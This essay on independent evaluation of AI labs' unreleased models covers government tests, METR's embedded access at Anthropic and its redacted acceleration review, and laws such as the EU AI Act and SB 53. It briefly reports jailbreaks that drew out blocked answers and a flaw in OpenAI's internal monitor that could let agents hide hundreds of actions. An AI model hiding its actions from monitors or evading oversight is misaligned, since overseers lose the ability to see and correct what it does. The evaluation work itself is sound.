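The US and UK governments have tested unreleased models since 2024. FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation* reports that their two institutes, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the AI Security Institute, compared an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the previous Sonnet and two OpenAI models. The upgraded Sonnet solved 90% of the cyber tasks meant for non-experts, more than the older Sonnet did, and 36% of those at apprentice level. The institutes published these results and also reported that jailbreaks drew out "answers that should have been prevented".

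That test compared two generations of a model. The UK institute later came closer to measuring the gap between restricted and public models by testing the restricted Mythos Preview and the public Claude Opus 4.6 on the same simulated network attack. It published scores for both, so government testers can evidently report on a model the public cannot use.

The American record on Fable 5 is less helpful. The public knows of the Center's favourable verdict on the safeguards only through Anthropic, and cannot tell from it how many attacks succeeded.

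The US institute's original agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI were voluntary and covered testing before and after release. It is unclear whether the early access that Anthropic promised the government in the June settlement covers a model like Model 2, which the company did not intend to release. A pre-release test also comes too late to inform anyone about the months when staff were already using the model.

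### Evaluators inside the companies

In an essay of 12 September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed that AI companies let independent evaluators work inside them. He committed Anthropic to this, and OpenAI pledged to match it.

Anthropic published its terms in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) on 15 October. METR was the first to get what the company calls employee-like access. Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to a Reuters report carried by NDTV, *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic cannot veto their findings on risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may question in public as long as it does not reveal what they cover.

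These terms are better than evaluators might have expected, because Reuters had reported earlier that week that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what reviewers could publish. Other evaluators have less freedom. Anthropic plans three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest tier need its approval to publish. SecureBio, the nonprofit that helped test gpt-oss, is in that tier while it reviews the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report.

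METR's access should be enough to compare an internal model with a public one, although the published terms do not require METR to do so. METR cannot see the model architecture, but it can compare scores without it. The lack of customer data is more of an obstacle, because METR could check Anthropic's figure for fallbacks in Fable 5 sessions only if the company supplied counts with customers' details removed.

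OpenAI had already tried a narrower arrangement. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to examine the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers found several new vulnerabilities, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitor. OpenAI says it has patched every one that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators have not verified the fixes.

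OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators had agreed not to disclose the redactions independently. The pilot shows that outsiders can find faults in a company's internal systems, but it did not measure how capable the models were.

### METR's review of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, is the most detailed outside account of unreleased models so far. METR studied how quickly Anthropic's models were improving and how much of the improvement came from using AI to do the research. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that METR's work began well before the embedded-evaluator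 programme and is separate from it.

The analysis took about 11 weeks. According to METR's list of what it received, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic provided benchmark scores for internal models, figures on training compute, staff surveys and records of how much it spent running AI agents. METR also interviewed about 15 key staff. In a few cases, Anthropic refused to provide relevant information because it was too sensitive.

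METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it said the true speedup could easily be 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. That argument is hard to maintain once the internal models are included. Outsiders had therefore been missing a change in the trend as well as the latest models.

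METR's work also filled in some missing dates. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July, Model 3 in August–September and Model 4 in September–October. Anthropic released a variant of Model 3 in the first half of November, so customers waited about one to three and a half months. If progress was 1.9 times as fast as before, that wait was equivalent to two to seven months of progress at the old pace.

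Anthropic staff using the most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what they had reported with Mythos 5. These figures are weak evidence that the newer model is twice as useful, because they come from informal Slack polls and interviews, and people are poor judges of how long a task would have taken them without AI.

Readers cannot check most of the reasoning. METR submitted a full report of about 100 pages and says Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. The redactions include the analysis of possible bottlenecks and the detailed description of the data. METR could freely state its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and say whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though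 some redactions were hard even to describe.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic said in the public version of its August risk report that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought more likely to be too high than too low, but it also called a factor above two plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was defensible, but it left out how close the estimate was to two.

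In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Someone with only the public version would have had trouble reaching the second conclusion.

Despite its access, METR relied on scores Anthropic had produced. It interpreted the company's data independently but did not set out to measure the gap between internal and public models.

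| Arrangement | What the checker examined | Comparison between versions | What the public received |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK institute's network attack test | Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 | Restricted against public | Scores for both |
| US Center's test of Fable 5 | Old and new safeguards | Before and after the change | Anthropic's account of the verdict |
| METR's acceleration review | Anthropic's data, including scores of internal models | Growth over time, with and without internal models | Conclusions, with most of the best evidence removed |
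| METR inside Anthropic | Internal systems, from October | Possible, but not required | Findings, subject to redactions METR can challenge |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI | Monitoring of internal agents | None | A broad summary |

### What the law requires

A government could require what these arrangements leave to a developer's goodwill. The European Union has the strongest powers. The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, and it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, using an API or other technical means, including access to source code. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

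But the Act's duties mostly depend on a company placing a model on the EU market. Its recitals exclude a model that its developer uses only for internal processes, if those processes are not essential to providing a product or service to others and people's rights are not affected. Anthropic could argue that Model 2 fits this description. The Commission could reply that a model which generates training data for Claude is essential to a product. The Commission clearly has the right to test Fable 5, but its right to test Model 2 is doubtful until that question is settled.

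California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that covers catastrophic risks from models they use internally, including the risk that a model evades oversight. They must also send summaries of their assessments of those risks to the state's Office of Emergency Services, by default every three months. These summaries are not public, and they need not include a comparison with the model on sale.

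SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. This could apply to a developer that knowingly exaggerated how well a public model's safeguards prevented catastrophic misuse, but would not apply to one that exaggerated how well its hidden model writes software.

New York amended its RAISE Act in 2026 to follow California's law closely. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. Illinois's SB 315 adds annual audits from 2028. An audit can be more thorough than a summary the company writes itself, but auditors normally check whether a company has met its obligations, so they would have a reason to measure a capability gap only if the law or the company's own framework called for it.

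The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is voluntary. Anthropic says the signatories pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. Each company can negotiate what those evaluators see.

| Law or pledge | Date | Does it reach models used only inside the company? | Does it require a comparison with the public version? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Enforcement since 2 August 2026 | Doubtful for purely internal use | No, though the Commission could make one for models within its reach |
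| California SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Yes, for catastrophic risk | No |
| New York RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | Yes, on California's pattern | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Audits from 2028 | Only as far as the duties being audited do | No |
| White House accord | 29 September 2026 | Depends on the access a company grants | No |

### Trade secrets and share sales

Companies' most common objection is that a proper check would expose trade secrets. McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder for others to check. But he argued that the details of what was speeding up Anthropic's research were commercially sensitive, and that publishing them could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about.

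This is a reasonable defence of hiding methods but a much weaker defence of hiding a gap, because two scores on the same tasks reveal little about how anyone built the models. Rivals can learn from the scores what is achievable, but OpenAI published its log-perplexity chart anyway. Nathan Calvin, quoted by Mowshowitz, argues that OpenAI's decision shows such figures can't be that sensitive. He suspects, without inside information, that the unredacted METR report contains the same measure for Anthropic's models.

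Mowshowitz suggests that Anthropic's share offering was also an obstacle to disclosure. Companies usually limit what they say in public during the quiet period after an offering, and Anthropic's lasted until 14 December. Section 11 of the US Securities Act also lets investors sue over misleading statements or omissions in the offering documents. If Anthropic published an important figure soon after the offering, investors could ask why it was missing from the prospectus. The quiet period explains a delay of weeks, but not a permanent refusal to publish.

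Ajeya Cotra of METR doubts that private access is enough. Writing in a personal capacity in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she argues that nobody can develop safety standards by relying on opaque judgement. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control, and companies do not make standardised claims about this risk that an auditor could confirm or refute. Her argument is about loss of control, where experts can disagree about the same evidence. A capability gap is easier to state as a number, so a developer that wanted to be believed could publish a claim precise enough to test.

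### Security, independence and staffing

Giving more outsiders access creates more ways for secrets to leak. In August, METR disclosed two security incidents. In March, attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models. In May, attackers had systematically probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through an endpoint that METR had exposed by accident. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security.

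Evaluators can reduce this risk by working on the company's premises. In the OpenAI pilot, they were accompanied and used OpenAI devices that never left the building. But a company could probably see any test run on its own machines, so the arrangement that best protects the model is the worst for keeping the questions secret. Data-retention rules create the same conflict when evaluators test remotely, and they led ARC Prize to refuse to test Fable 5 at launch. A trusted execution environment could keep both the questions and the weights private if both sides trusted the hardware. A cheaper solution is to write new questions for each important test and assume that the developer will keep them.

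Companies also choose their evaluators, which gives those evaluators a reason to stay on good terms with them. METR takes no payment for its assessments and is funded by donations, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. In August it announced about $71 million in new commitments over six months, according to METR's *Updates*. But it receives access and free tokens from the companies it examines. Anthropic says evaluators should not depend on the company financially or operationally. METR is closer to financial independence than to operational independence, since it could not do this work if Anthropic withdrew its access.

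METR's record suggests that this has not stopped it from criticizing developers. In May it published its disagreement with the reasoning in Anthropic's February risk report, and it expected Anthropic to revise the public text as a result. But this evidence is one-sided, because outsiders see only the criticisms METR publishes, not any it decides to leave out. A neutral board like the one the Stanford survey proposed for staged releases would ease the pressure on evaluators.

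Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs thinks the team at Anthropic is too small. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he told Global Security Mag in *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He contrasts them with the examiners inside large banks, who come in teams, rotate and follow decades of established practice. He expects the six to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. That is a serious problem for vouching for a whole company, but comparing two models on a few hundred tasks is a much smaller job.

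Competitors have the staff and skill to check a developer's claim. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models and published the results. But OpenAI says they tested only models that were already public. Each company would have even more reason to withhold an unreleased model from a rival than from METR.
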